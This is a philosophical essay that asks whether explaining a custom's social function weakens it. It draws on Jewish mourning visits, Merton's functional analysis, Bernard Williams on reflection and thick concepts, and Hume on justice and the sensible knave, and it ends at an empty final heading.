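# Whether making a custom's function explicit undermines the custom

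## What it means to make a custom's function explicit

A custom is a practice that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow, and that newcomers learn mainly from people who already follow it. Greetings, funeral rites, food taboos and rules of hospitality are all customs. Many customs serve useful functions that their followers do not have in mind, and much of sociology and anthropology consists of identifying those functions. What happens to a custom once its followers are told its function is disputed. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge, and other philosophers have described practices that work only if people do not follow them for the sake of their function. The opposing, common-sense view is that people do something more willingly when they can see the point of it.

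### The mourning visits

The visits that Jews pay to a bereaved household in the week after a burial show most of what is at issue. The week is called shiva, from the Hebrew for seven. The Pluralism Project's *Funeral and Mourning* describes the custom. The immediate family stays at home, where they cover the mirrors, light a memorial candle and sit on low stools. By tradition, they leave only for a Sabbath service. The community comes to them with food, and a quorum for prayer (traditionally ten men) gathers at the house each day.

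People who visit mourners have participants' reasons for going, meaning the reasons that people inside a custom give for following it. In the translation given in *End-of-Life in Halakha #9*, on the online library Sefaria, the medieval jurist Maimonides lists comforting mourners among the commandments that the rabbis instituted, and places it under the biblical command to love one's neighbor. In Sefaria's translation of the Talmud, the central compilation of rabbinic law and debate, Rav Ḥisda teaches that a dead person's soul mourns for him through all seven days. Rav Yehuda adds that when someone dies and leaves nobody to comfort, ten people should go and sit in his place. He did this for a man in his own neighborhood, who came to him in a dream after the seven days to thank him. By these accounts, visitors owe the visit to both the bereaved and the dead.

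A sociologist might say instead that the visits keep the bereaved from isolation when they are likely to withdraw. This is a functional explanation, which accounts for a custom by what it does for the group rather than by the reasons participants give. Schindler (1976), in *The Halachic Framework of Mourning and Bereavement and its Implications*, offered social workers in Israel a similar explanation after the Yom Kippur War. He argued that Jewish mourning law eases the return of the bereaved to society by giving them structure and support. Fishbane (1989), in *Jewish Mourning Rites*, gave a more elaborate functional explanation. He attended services at an Orthodox synagogue in a Canadian suburb for about two years, took part in ten funerals and the mourning that followed, and interviewed the mourners and their rabbi. He concluded that the rites bring survivors back into the religious community,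 partly by moving them into roles the dead person had left vacant.

Fishbane called this function latent "but sometimes overt". *How Jews Comfort the Bereaved*, a religious guide on the website of the Hasidic movement Chabad, begins with sacred obligation and the imitation of God, who comforted Isaac after Abraham's death. Two paragraphs later, it gives the relief of intense loneliness as the fundamental purpose of the condolence call. So at least some participants already know the function that the sociologist describes, though the example of condolence calls still separates the two kinds of account well enough.

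### Latent and manifest functions

The standard vocabulary comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton's *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957). A manifest function is a consequence that helps a person or group adapt and that people intended. A latent function also helps them adapt, but people neither intend nor recognize it. Merton wanted to stop sociologists from confusing motives with functions, which in his view vary independently. His best-known illustration is the Hopi ceremony for rain. Meteorologists agree that the ceremony does not produce rain, and an observer who considers only that fact will call it a superstition, which Merton regarded as name-calling in place of analysis. But the ceremony brings the scattered members of a group together in a common activity, and it may strengthen their group identity whether or not it rains.

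Merton defines a latent function as one that participants neither intend nor recognize, and an explanation affects these two conditions differently. A neighbor who hears the isolation account and believes it now recognizes the function, but she need not intend it. She may go on visiting because she owes the visit and regard the comfort as a welcome result, in which case the function is neither latent nor quite manifest for her. Much of the argument about disclosure depends on whether people can keep recognizing a function without intending it, or whether recognition tends to lead to intention.

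*How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) separates two uses of the word "function". A thing has a proper function when it is there because of what it does, and whoever claims this has to supply a history of selection or reinforcement that connects the effect to the thing's survival. A role function is only what the thing does in some setting. For example, a knife can tighten a loose screw, but that is not why there are knives. In this report, a custom's function is a proper function, meaning an effect that benefits the group or its members and helps explain why the custom persists.

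By that standard, the isolation account needs evidence of a process that keeps the custom going, as well as evidence that visits comfort people. Perhaps people who had visitors in their own grief become reliable visitors afterwards, or communities that neglected their mourners lost them. Fishbane's observations are evidence about how the rites work in one synagogue, but they cannot settle why Jews have gone on visiting mourners for so many centuries. An explanation of this kind can therefore identify a real benefit of a custom but be wrong about why the custom persists, and a listener will seldom be able to tell.

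In his "Paradigm for Functional Analysis in Sociology", a checklist for researchers in his book *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton asks what follows when a latent function becomes manifest, but leaves the direction of the effect open. Elsewhere in the book he observes that people who see only the manifest consequences of a practice easily judge it in black and white, and that awareness of the latent ones complicates the judgment. That could help a custom as easily as harm it, since someone who had dismissed the rain ceremony as a waste of time might think better of it.

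### How an explanation could weaken the visits

An explanation could weaken a custom in at least four ways. It could replace the participants' motive, expose a false belief they relied on, show when the custom could be skipped or replaced, or change what other people infer from observance. Several of these may happen at once, but they are different processes and require different evidence.

Suppose a man has always gone to houses of mourning because he owes the family a visit. He hears that the visits prevent isolation, finds this convincing, and from then on goes for that reason. His outward behavior is the same, but his reason for going may now be weaker. When he felt he owed the visit, he went even on a wet evening when he was tired and had hardly known the deceased. If his aim is to relieve loneliness, he has to weigh the visit against everything else he might do that evening, including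 other ways of relieving loneliness. The mourner may also notice the change, since a guest who comes to give support might behave slightly differently from one who comes to pay respects. Whether the new motive really replaces the old one is a question for psychology. If motives and functions vary independently, as Merton held, then learning the custom's function does not force him to change his motive.

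The risk to belief is clearest for the idea that the visits benefit the dead. Hidabroot, an Orthodox Jewish website, still tells its readers that the soul remains connected to the home during the mourning period and benefits from what happens there. Someone who takes the isolation account to be the real reason for the visits may conclude that the soul was never the reason, and then that no soul is present. This inference is poor, since the visits could both comfort the living and benefit the dead. In the Hopi case, meteorology counts against the belief about rain, and the sociologist only adds that the ceremony has another use. But an explanation can weaken a belief without refuting it. If comforting the living is enough to explain why the custom survived, a believer has one less reason to think that such an old practice must rest on a truth.

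How much this matters depends on how much the custom relied on the belief, which may be less than an outsider expects. The Talmud records a disagreement over how long the dead know what people say in front of them. One rabbi thought they know until the grave closes, and another thought they know until the flesh decays. Shiva begins after the burial, so a visitor who held the first opinion could hardly suppose that the dead man was listening, but he could still think that he owed the visit.

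A person who knows what a custom is for can also ask whether it is necessary this time. According to *Sociocultural Systems*, Merton called it a major theorem of functional analysis that different items may fulfill the same function. Beliefnet's *Community Check-up* (2009) applies the idea to the Kaddish, the prayer that a mourner recites standing among others, three times a day for the first thirty days and for eleven months after the death of a parent. It remarks that a support group might do something similar. The same reasoning applies to visits. A widow with a house full of relatives is not isolated, so perhaps a telephone call will do. Hidabroot accepts a call or a letter as partly sufficient when distance prevents a visit, but prefers the visit because it honors both the living and the dead. If the visit is only meant to prevent isolation, honoring the dead is no longer a reason to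 prefer it. Some mourners would welcome the exemption. A columnist in The Jerusalem Post concedes that certain Jews see the week of callers as a burden and an intrusion, but thinks the week eases the loss.

Rav Yehuda's neighbor is the clearest case of a custom applying where its function does not. He left no mourners, so someone who knew only that the custom keeps mourners from isolation would have no reason to send ten people to sit in his empty house. In other cases, the guide's rules don't call for a visit even though one would seem to relieve a mourner's loneliness. Callers customarily stay away on the Sabbath, and they owe no visit to a mourner who has gone back to work in violation of the tradition.

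A custom may also have several functions, so a person who makes an exception to it can reason correctly from a true account of one function and still damage another that nobody mentioned. In Fishbane's synagogue, the mourners who came to recite the Kaddish made up most of the daily quorum, and he thought the synagogue's other activities might lack a legitimate basis without it. A support group for mourners would not supply that quorum.

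The meaning of a visit may change as well. In J. Weekly, a Jewish newspaper in California, a mourner recalls how much it meant that friends had interrupted their daily lives to show that they cared. If the whole community came to think of shiva as a remedy for isolation, a widow might take a visit as a sign that her neighbors think she is not coping. A neighbor's absence, once a slight, might mean only that he thought she had enough company. The change need not be for the worse, since a voluntary visit can be better evidence of affection than an obligatory one. But if the comfort lay partly in the old meaning, the visit may comfort her less.

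### How it could strengthen them

The same explanation could give people a further motive. A man who goes because he owes the visit may go more readily if he also believes that it helps. Some religious writers seem to expect this. *How Jews Comfort the Bereaved* encourages visitors to speak of the deceased, and cites in support a study of acute grief which found that bereaved people feel an urge to talk about the person they have lost. Fishbane's congregation had about eight hundred member families, and outside the clergy no more than ten of them described themselves as observant. Before each funeral the rabbi usually visited the family, taught them the laws and gave them a book explaining those laws. For people who do not feel bound by religious law in general, the good that a visit does may be the most persuasive reason to make one.

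None of this establishes that the explanations worked. Fishbane himself thought the mourners considered the rites important because the community told them so and agreed that this was proper behavior. If he was right, the book of explanations contributed little to their view.

### Explanation, criticism and shared knowledge

Explaining a custom is different from criticizing it. Muller points out in *A Mertonian Toolkit* that latent functions may be beneficial, harmful or mixed, and that the insight that institutions have them has long been central to conservative thought. In practice, explanation and criticism often appear together. Fishbane quotes the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who wrote that a group can support the bereaved warmly while ruthlessly exploiting their status in its funeral rhetoric for its own purposes. A congregant who read that and stopped attending funerals might be reacting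 to the charge of exploitation rather than to the news that funerals serve the group.

A false explanation can also affect a custom, because people respond to what they believe. If someone wrongly tells a congregation that the visits began as a way to check on the dead man's debts, some members may stay at home. The remedy is to correct the error. A true explanation with the same result is a harder problem, because there is no error to correct. False explanations are not rare, either. Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa note that critics have long accused functional accounts of circular reasoning.

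The effect of an explanation also depends on who knows it. One neighbor may have read Fishbane's article in an anthropology journal. Or every neighbor may have read it privately, each supposing that the others still visit out of reverence. Or the rabbi may give the explanation from the pulpit, so that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. A single reader can lose a motive or a belief, or start to make exceptions, even if no one else has heard the explanation. But the message a visit carries depends on what visitor and mourner each suppose the other thinks, so it should change mainly when the knowledge is shared.

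### What would count as undermining

If an explanation undermined the visits, the clearest sign would be fewer visitors, or visits to fewer houses. Observance might also become less exact. The guide asks visitors to offer no greeting, to stay silent until the mourner speaks, and to leave with a set phrase that places the mourner among the mourners of Zion and Jerusalem. People could keep visiting but drop all these practices. How serious that would be depends on whether the practices contribute to the effect of the visits, which is often unknown. Or the visits might continue in full and in the correct form but no longer relieve anyone's loneliness. A researcher who counted visitors would miss this last kind of failure, and might record a success if a well-publicized explanation brought more visitors but each of them did less good.

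Customs also change for other reasons. Fishbane's mourners kept the public rites, but he assumed that they ignored private ones such as the bans on bathing and sexual relations. The older custom was to tear one's own garment, but they tore a tie or kerchief that the funeral home gave them. They ended the week with a walk around the block, which religious law does not provide for, and two of the women recited the Kaddish regularly. He attributed such changes to Christian influence, the habits of non-observant Jews and the changed position of women, not to anyone explaining what the rites were for. A decline that follows an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation caused it. Better evidence would come from comparing groups that are alike except that one has heard what the custom does.

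## Bernard Williams on how reflection can destroy ethical knowledge

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams argued that people can lose ethical knowledge by reflecting on the concepts in which they hold it. By reflection he meant standing back from one's practices to ask what they rest on and whether to keep them. He called the conclusion "notably un-Socratic", since Socrates had believed that nothing unreflective could be knowledge. The argument is about concepts rather than customs, but people learn many customs together with the terms for judging those who keep or break them. For example, members of a community may call it heartless to stay away from a house of mourning. If they stopped thinking in such terms, they would lose one of their reasons for going.

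### Thick concepts in an unreflective society

"Heartless" expresses what Williams called a thick ethical concept, which describes an act and gives a reason for or against it. His own examples include coward, lie, brutality and gratitude. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, uses infidelity. Accusing a man of infidelity condemns him, but the accusation is false if he never broke an agreement. Right, good and ought are thin concepts because they recommend or condemn an act without describing it in much detail.

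Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society to find out whether people can have knowledge in thick terms. The society is as homogeneous as possible, with little general reflection, and its members all use the same thick concepts without asking whether they should. He knew that real traditional societies contain some questioning and criticism, and left them out only to separate the issues.

To know something, a person must believe it, it must be true, and the belief must not be true by accident. Someone who sees that a die has come up six knows it, because if it had come up four he would have believed that instead. Members of the hypertraditional society can meet this last condition. For example, they withdraw a charge of cowardice when they learn that the man had orders to retreat. Their judgments must also be true to count as knowledge. Williams argued that a visiting anthropologist can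 call them true even if she understands the concept involved but does not share it, and so cannot apply it in her own voice. He compared her position to that of an outsider hearing school slang. Pupils call one building "Weeds", and by convention only pupils may use the name. An outsider cannot properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but she can report that a pupil said so and add that what the pupil said is true.

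Magic is a harder case because claims about magical influence are causal claims, so an outsider can judge them false even when the believer has followed every local rule for making them. Ethical judgments might be like this if each of them implied that the society's way of living is right. For Williams, whether they do depends on how one sees the society. On an objectivist view, its members are trying to discover the same truth about values as everyone else, and their judgments have implications they have never examined, so they are very unlikely to have knowledge. On a nonobjectivist view, which Williams preferred, the judgments are part of a way of living and don't imply answers to questions that nobody there has asked. The members have knowledge to lose only on this second view, so anyone who thinks of ethics as a search for one truth can reject the argument at the start.

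### The argument

The rest of the reasoning is short.

1. People in an unreflective society can have knowledge when they apply their thick concepts carefully.
2. Reflection can lead them to give up the outlook that gives such a concept its point.
3. Without that outlook they can no longer use the concept in their own voice, so they can no longer form the beliefs that made up the knowledge.
4. Reflection does not supply new ethical knowledge in its place.
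5. So reflection can destroy ethical knowledge.

Williams needs the claim about replacement because, without it, the change might just replace worse ethical knowledge with better. He thought that people who have lost their thick concepts fall back on thin ones, and he saw no hope that people could come to agree about what is right by discovering how things are, as they can in science. He allowed that people who lose their thick concepts may learn a good deal about history and human nature in the process.

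By "destroy" Williams meant that people lose the ability to have a certain kind of knowledge, not that their true beliefs become false or that they never had the knowledge. When they look back on their earlier beliefs, they see them as the anthropologist did, as knowledge they do not share.

Moore separates this from less surprising ways in which thinking can make someone lose knowledge. A juggler who thinks about what his hands are doing may no longer know how to go on. He has lost a skill, but only by bad luck, since he could have kept juggling while thinking about his hands. A flustered examinee who asks herself why she is about to write "Early Gothic" may stop knowing that this is the answer. Her knowledge is propositional (knowledge that something is so), but she too might easily have kept it. A man who knows how to avoid facing an unpleasant truth about himself cannot keep avoiding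 it while reflecting that he is doing so, but he loses a kind of skill rather than propositional knowledge. In the cases that interested Williams, reflection need not destroy people's propositional knowledge, but once it does, they can recover it only if something stops them from thinking about what they are doing.

### Chastity, and a distinction based on a mistake

Moore quotes Williams's own example of a lost concept, chastity. Williams wrote that over the past two centuries or less modern societies have given up, lost hold of or drifted away from the concept. Hilary Putnam, in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, a chapter of *Renewing Philosophy* (1992), imagines an Elder Jones who criticizes a woman called Matilda for not being chaste. If Jones has good grounds and has made no mistake by his society's standards, he knows something about Matilda. A descendant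 who reads his diary may understand him perfectly well and could even predict what he would have said about other women. But she would not call anyone unchaste herself, because she does not believe there is such a fault. On Williams's view, she could learn everything Matilda ever did and still not share what Jones knew.

The example of chastity is better evidence that ethical knowledge can disappear than that reflection destroys it. People can stop using a concept without reflecting on it, and contraception or the changed legal position of women may have weakened the concept of chastity as much as any argument did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) describes the loss more broadly, saying that such knowledge is lost when the concept and its social context disappear.

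Moore imagines a case in which the cause is clearer. People use a thick concept to draw a distinction that they believe matches a genetic difference, and then discover there is no such difference. The concept does not do what they thought it did, though it has not turned out false, since only judgments can be true or false. They can hardly go back to using it while they remember this, because the distinction now looks arbitrary to them.

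Scanlon (2003), in *Thickness and Theory*, remarks that there are plenty of thick concepts one would not want to use, the obvious case being those that presuppose racist views. Few people would regret losing a concept of that kind. Williams himself denied that having ethical knowledge is necessarily the best ethical state. So even if reflection destroys ethical knowledge, it does not follow that people should have avoided reflecting.

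### Whether thick concepts can be split

Some philosophers would deny that Jones's descendant lacks any knowledge that Jones had. In their view, a thick concept consists of a description and an attitude, which can be separated. Calling a man a coward, for example, describes his attitude to danger and also expresses disapproval of it. Pryor (2009), in *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge*, names R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn as two central defenders of this position, and Moore lists Blackburn among the critics of Williams's doctrine. If they are right, reflection removes only the disapproval. Anyone could still know, in neutral words, whatever Jones knew about Matilda, so it would be needlessly paradoxical to call this change of attitude "destroyed knowledge".

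Williams replied that there may be no neutral words that pick out the same acts. Putnam attributes the argument to Iris Murdoch and John McDowell, and illustrates it with the word "cruelty". Someone who had studied the word without imagining what its users care about could predict that they would apply it to torture, but he would be baffled when they called some apparent kindnesses subtle forms of cruelty. To predict how they would apply the word to new cases, he would need to understand its evaluative point, even if he did not share it.

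Scanlon points out a problem with this reply. If people have to be guided by a concept's evaluative point to see where it applies, then the facts alone do not settle its application, and the judgments are only as objective as the values behind them. Williams did not claim that the values were objective, so he could accept this, but it makes his talk of knowledge harder to defend. Moore also lists McDowell as a dissenter, though McDowell agrees with Williams that fact and value are inseparable in these concepts. Pryor places McDowell among those who go on to claim more objectivity for ethics than Williams thought the concepts could support. On such a view, people who give up a concept after reflection may simply be correcting an error.

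This dispute matters less for customs than one might expect. Even if thick concepts do split into a description and an attitude, a person who has lost only the attitude has lost the part that moved her to act. A neighbor who can still say which absences people used to call heartless, but no longer minds them, has one less reason to visit.

### Recognizing knowledge without sharing it

Moore builds a different objection from Williams's earlier book *Descartes: The Project of Pure Enquiry* (1978), which describes knowledge as knowledge of "what is there anyway". Suppose two people from different societies each know something, and nobody could combine their judgments into a single view. By the reasoning of the earlier book, there must be an account of how both judgments can be knowledge of the same world. Anyone who gives this account has to stand back from both judgments, which is a form of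 reflection, and still do justice to what each person knows. So the knowledge must be able to survive reflection.

Moore answers that the account only requires someone to see that the two people have knowledge, and that she can do this without sharing it. He compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. A person uses the word "cats" to say that cats have four legs, and mentions it to say that "cats" has four letters. Similarly, a historian could explain how the concept of chastity helped people to live together, and why they applied it as they did, without calling anybody chaste.

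Moore adds an analogy with tense. Before 1969, people knew that no one had ever walked on the moon. People today can see that they knew it, and how, but cannot know it themselves, because they live at a different time. A change of ethical outlook could have a similar effect. Moore prefers this analogy to the one with school slang, because an outsider to the school can state the same fact by using another name for the building. He cites Warren Quinn's *Reflection and the loss of moral knowledge* in connection with that weakness. It is less clear that anyone can restate what people knew about the moon, because the sentence "Before 1969, no one had ever walked on the moon" refers to a date that had no part in the original thought. Moore concedes that his own analogy is imperfect too. People today can still judge, wrongly, that no one has ever walked on the moon, whereas people who have lost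 a thick concept cannot use it even to say something false.

The analogy makes it easier to believe that people can lose access to something they once knew, but it does not explain how reflection could cause that loss.

### Why the loss should be irrecoverable

Nobody can return to 1968 because time passes regardless, but it is less obvious why a person could not return to an outlook she has abandoned through reflection. Moore argued against Williams's doctrine in 1991 and later came to defend much of it, but he says he is "much more sceptical" about the claim that such a person cannot go back.

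Williams contrasts thick ethical concepts with those of Euclidean geometry. Physical space has turned out not to be Euclidean, so people might one day abandon the concepts of Euclidean geometry, but they could always take them up again to prove theorems. Thick ethical concepts have no such purely theoretical use. To use one is to accept certain reasons for acting, which requires some confidence in the concept. A person who has lost that confidence will not easily regain it while she remembers why she gave up the concept.

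The strength of this "cannot" is unsettled. It might mean that people find the return psychologically impossible, that no society could bring it about, or that no state of mind a person could reach while aware of the objection would count as confidence. Moore gives the example of a man who knows there is a table in front of him until he begins to doubt his senses, as Descartes did. Moore thinks it would not be absurd to say that this man cannot properly regain his confidence while he reflects, and that the same may hold in ethics. But most people who entertain Cartesian doubts soon become sure of the table again by thinking about something else. This is compatible with Williams's claim but makes the loss look less serious.

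Williams argued that ethical reflection is harder for a society to put aside than for a person. A person can set out to become less reflective, but to succeed she must forget that she did so. In a society, some people will not want to forget, and they will keep reminding everyone else. This makes a planned return to an older outlook unlikely to work, but it does not rule out a slow, unplanned change.

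### What follows for functional explanation

On Moore's reading, a concept like chastity declines because people learn something about history or human nature that shows a supporting belief to be false. If so, explaining a custom's function should undermine the custom only where the explanation contradicts something participants believe. Explaining mourning visits as a protection against isolation does not contradict the belief that neighbors owe the visit, or the judgment that staying away is heartless. Someone can accept the explanation and keep using every concept she used before. If a group calls a certain meat unclean and believes it causes disease, their concept is more vulnerable. When an anthropologist tells them that the meat is harmless and that the rule survives because it holds the group together, it is the first claim that undermines the concept, much as meteorology does in the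 Hopi case.

But people may also give up a concept without any of their beliefs being refuted. In his later commentary on Williams's book, Moore says that people may abandon thick concepts simply because they become aware of alternatives. Pryor defends the related view that once people ask whether a concept is the best one for regulating their social life, they cannot answer yes without begging the question, and noticing this may gradually erode their confidence in the concept. A functional explanation can easily prompt people to ask this, because it brings to mind Merton's point that some other practice could do the same job. So an explanation that falsifies no belief may still undermine a concept, though it need not.

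Williams also argued that the explanation cannot settle the doubt it raises. People can learn how color vision works and go on calling grass green, because the theory shows how seeing colors helps them find their way around the physical world. An explanation of thick concepts would show that they help people find their way around some social world, but that is true of almost any society's concepts. Learning that mourning visits relieve loneliness would not tell a reflective person whether her society's way of life is a good one compared with others, which is what she wants to know.

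Putnam doubts the contrast with science on which much of this depends. Williams thought that scientists could in principle arrive at an "absolute conception" of the world, a description that any investigators could reach, however different from humans. Putnam objects that nobody can define supply and demand in the language of physics, so a physicist cannot explain how they are related. Williams answered that such local descriptions are like views of a scene from particular places, and that an objective description of the scene can explain those views. If Putnam is right and no description is free of a point of view, people have less reason to be disturbed when they find that their ethical concepts depend on one.

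Some explanations harm a custom more than others because of what they say the custom is for. Williams distinguished between discrediting the myths that once justified social hierarchies intellectually and discrediting them ethically. A natural explanation of why people believed in the hierarchy is enough to discredit their justification intellectually. It is discredited ethically if they accepted it only because of the power it was supposed to justify. People who defer to their elders are unlikely to be offended by the explanation that deference passes on experience, but the young have a grievance if the explanation is that the elders taught deference to keep the land.

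Understanding what a concept is for need not undermine it, and was part of Williams's own method. Queloz and Krishnan, in *Williams's Debt to Wittgenstein*, a chapter in *Bernard Williams on Philosophy and History*, trace his anthropological interest in thick concepts and their point to Wittgenstein. Pryor holds that groups develop such concepts because they already have an interest in encouraging some conduct and discouraging other conduct, and that nobody properly understands such a concept without knowing why the group singled out that conduct. On this account, a person who learns a concept's function might find that she still has the interest it serves, and so have a reason to keep it.

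The argument is also limited to customs that people follow at least partly because of thick concepts, and its conclusion is about what those people know rather than what they do. Neighbors who no longer judge it heartless to stay away may keep visiting out of affection or habit.

### Confidence

Altham, another of the dissenters on Moore's list, says in *Reflection and confidence* that reflection plays a mainly discouraging part in Williams's book. Williams does not seem to have softened the doctrine later, since *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture on his philosophy, counts it among the many views on which he never changed his mind. But he thought that some thick concepts survive reflection, and that a practice that uses them is more stable under general doubts about ethics than one that does without them.

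After reflecting, people need what Williams called confidence if they are to go on using such concepts. He introduced the idea because he rejected two other accounts of ethical conviction. The first equates conviction with certainty, but faith in certainty does not help people who cannot agree on what to be certain of. The second holds that conviction comes from a decision, but people who are uncertain are also uncertain what to decide, and convictions, unlike ordinary decisions, have to come to a person. Confidence is mainly a social state. Individuals have it because their upbringing, their institutions and the way people around them talk support it, and an individual without that support holds her attitudes more self-consciously.

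Rational argument can strengthen or weaken confidence, but Williams did not think philosophy could tell anyone how to produce it. Confidence is also only one good among others. He expected that attempts to create it by suppressing argument would probably fail, and would sacrifice other goods even if they worked. He wanted confidence to come from strength, not from self-deception or dogmatism.

If he was right, the effect of an explanation depends heavily on who hears it. Fishbane's mourners took their view of the rites from their community, and they would keep its support after hearing a functional explanation as long as their neighbors kept visiting and expected others to visit too. The same explanation might have more effect on someone who had moved to a city where nobody she knew sat shiva, even if she found it no more convincing than they did.

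## Hume on whether justice survives knowledge of its origin

The Scottish philosopher David Hume expected people to think better of justice once they understood where it came from. He explained its origin in Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) and claimed at the end of the book that moral feeling grows stronger when people trace it to its source. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he described a man who understands what justice is for and cheats whenever he can do so safely.

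Hume used "justice" mostly to mean respect for other people's property. He called it an artificial virtue, one that exists only because people have settled on a convention, unlike natural virtues such as a parent's affection for a child. Queloz (2021), in *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, gives promise-keeping and allegiance to a government as further examples of artificial virtues.

### The first motive

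Hume held that an action is virtuous only as a sign of a virtuous motive. Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Hume on the Artificial Virtues*, explains the difficulty this creates. Suppose a man leaves his neighbor's goods alone only because doing so is virtuous. His motive is supposed to make his restraint virtuous, but if that motive is just the wish to do something virtuous, nothing yet makes restraint virtuous rather than some other action. Sayre-McCord compares this to two lovers who each want only to satisfy the other's desires. Neither has a reason to do anything in particular until one of them wants something else. So people must have had some other motive for respecting property before they could regard it as a duty.

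Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, looked for that motive in the circumstances that make property a problem. Nobody can steal another person's peace of mind, and a man who injures someone's body gains no use of it. But a thief can carry off possessions undamaged, and there are too few to go round. Hume thought that in most people the kind affections, taken together, outweigh the selfish ones, and pointed out that most heads of households spend the largest part of their fortunes on their wives and children. But people who love their own families best will compete for goods on their families' behalf, so he considered this limited generosity almost as dangerous to a large society as selfishness. If either scarcity or this partiality disappeared, justice would be useless. Nobody needs rules of property for air, and close friends share things without asking whose they are.

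People who grow up in families learn the advantages of living together. They notice that quarrels over possessions threaten those advantages, and each sees that he would do well to leave other people's goods alone if they left his alone. They need not promise anything, just as two men rowing a boat, in Hume's comparison, pull together without having given their word. According to Queloz, each person has to know that he gains by restraint if others practice it, that the others are in the same position, and that they recognize all this too. Until people know this, anyone who held back would only expose himself to loss. They restrain their self-interest out of self-interest, because people acquire more in a peaceful society than in a violent one.

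### How approval follows

Self-interest explains why people keep the rules of justice, but not why they admire others for keeping them. In a small society, anyone can see the trouble that follows a theft, but in a large nation the connection is harder to see, and smaller, nearer gains tempt people to break the rules. Yet people still mind when others are unjust, even if the injustice does not affect them. Hume attributed this to sympathy, by which he meant the capacity to share other people's feelings. Spectators share the victim's distress and express it by calling the act wrong. They come to judge themselves by the same standard, partly because they also share other people's disapproval of them. Parents and politicians then strengthen the feeling, as does the wish for a good reputation.

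On Hume's account, the function of justice was manifest, in Merton's sense, to the people who first kept its rules, and became less obvious as societies grew. So a philosopher who explains that function is partly reminding people of it. But Hume did not offer this account as history. He thought people had always lived in some kind of society, and he called the state of nature a "mere philosophical fiction" that helps show what justice is for.

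Keeping the rules does not always serve the public. In Hume's example, a good man who returns a great fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot" acts justly, but the public would be better off if he kept the money. An honest person may also ruin himself by a single act of integrity. Hume thought that nobody could separate these losses from the benefits of the rules, because property must be stable and only general rules can make it so. In the *Enquiry*, as Queloz notes, he compared justice to a vault in which each stone would fall if the others did not support it. The comparison shows why one person's restraint is useless without other people's. It fits less well when one person cheats, since a large society does not collapse as a result.

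### The moral sense reflecting on itself

At the end of Book 3 (Hume Texts Online), Hume argues that the moral sense "must certainly acquire new force" when it approves of the principles it came from. Someone who asks why she condemns theft will find that she shares the distress of its victims and cares about the good of society. She already approves of both, so the discovery gives her another reason to value her feeling and no reason to distrust it. Hume contrasts this with the theory that the moral sense is an original instinct. Someone who believed that theory could still defend virtue, but she would find nothing further behind the instinct to approve of. He extends the argument to justice, reasoning that people's approval of justice is natural even though justice itself is artificial.

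A moral sense could fail this test. If rulers had invented all praise of honesty to make their subjects easier to govern, subjects who learned this might well condemn the manipulation that produced their regard for honesty. Hume complained that some writers on morals had taken a view of this kind too far. He admitted that politicians encourage esteem for justice to make governing easier, but thought they could only extend feelings that people already had. Without such feelings, people would find words like "honourable" as meaningless as an unknown language.

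Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, calls this way of defending morality reflective endorsement. On this method, morality has authority over people if they are still inclined to endorse its claims once they know the true theory of morality. Hume therefore does not need a discovery about how things are that would bring everyone to agree, which Williams thought ethics lacked.

Whether people who learn the theory become more attached to justice is a factual question, and Hume offered no evidence about it. A few lines later he was more cautious. He compared himself to an anatomist, who should not compete with a painter because his close views of the body have "something hideous, or at least minute" about them. But the painter still needs the anatomist's advice, and Hume hoped his theory would make moral teaching more accurate and persuasive. Adam Smith, whose criticism Queloz discusses,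 denied that usefulness is the main source of moral approval, since people would then praise a man for the same reason they praise a chest of drawers. But he accepted that noticing a virtue's usefulness can enliven people's approval of it.

Hume also considered the worry that people might drop justice once they knew humans had invented it, as they drop fashions. He replied that the interest behind justice is the greatest imaginable, that no other invention could serve it, and that its usefulness is obvious from the first formation of society. Few customs meet all these conditions. Mourning visits do not, if a telephone call can serve some of the same purposes. Even for property, the argument supports less than Hume may have wanted. Queloz observes that Hume's detailed rules, on matters such as first occupation, long possession and inheritance, closely resemble the property law of his day,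 and that there is room for variation. Someone who accepts that society needs some rule of property may still think the existing rule favors people whose families already own land.

Chastity fits the argument even less well. In the *Enquiry*, Hume lists it with justice among the qualities that people esteem solely because they promote the good of society. If Williams was right that modern societies have since lost the concept, either its usefulness did not protect it or it had stopped being useful.

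### The sensible knave

Hume concedes in the *Enquiry* that self-interest may sometimes count against justice, though against no other virtue. A "sensible knave" accepts that no society could survive without respect for property, but sees that a particular theft or broken promise may make him much richer without doing society much harm. He grants that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but thinks the wisest man observes the rule and takes advantage of the exceptions.

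The knave understands the function of justice. He would not want the rules abolished, since he relies on other people to keep them. In *A 'Sensible Knave'?*, Pigden considers two replies to the knave. One is that society would collapse if everybody cheated, but the knave can answer that other people will not cheat just because he does. The other is that he sets a bad example, but he cheats in secret.

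Hume admitted that it would be "a little difficult" to find an argument that would satisfy the knave. If the thought of treachery does not repel him, he has lost a considerable motive to virtue and will probably act accordingly. Honest people do feel that revulsion, and they also need peace of mind and a good opinion of themselves, which the knave gives up for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Hume added that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation often give in to a larger temptation and permanently lose their reputation.

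Pigden takes this to mean that Hume has no argument that would move the knave. Hume's claim that no profit can outweigh the dislike of treachery in "ingenuous natures" is nearly a tautology, since such people are those who care more about honesty than money. The warning about larger temptations applies only to knaves who lack self-control. Pigden also thinks that Jane Austen saw further than Hume, who believed that injustice was the only vice that could be in a person's interest. Her Mr Elliot, in *Persuasion*, is ungrateful, greedy and deceitful, but successful and reasonably happy. In a society divided by class and sex, a man who treats his equals decently can often exploit his inferiors without losing the esteem of anyone he needs. Hume's own precaution was to recommend designing governments as if everyone were a knave, although he thought most people were not.

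### Whether justice rests on a mistake

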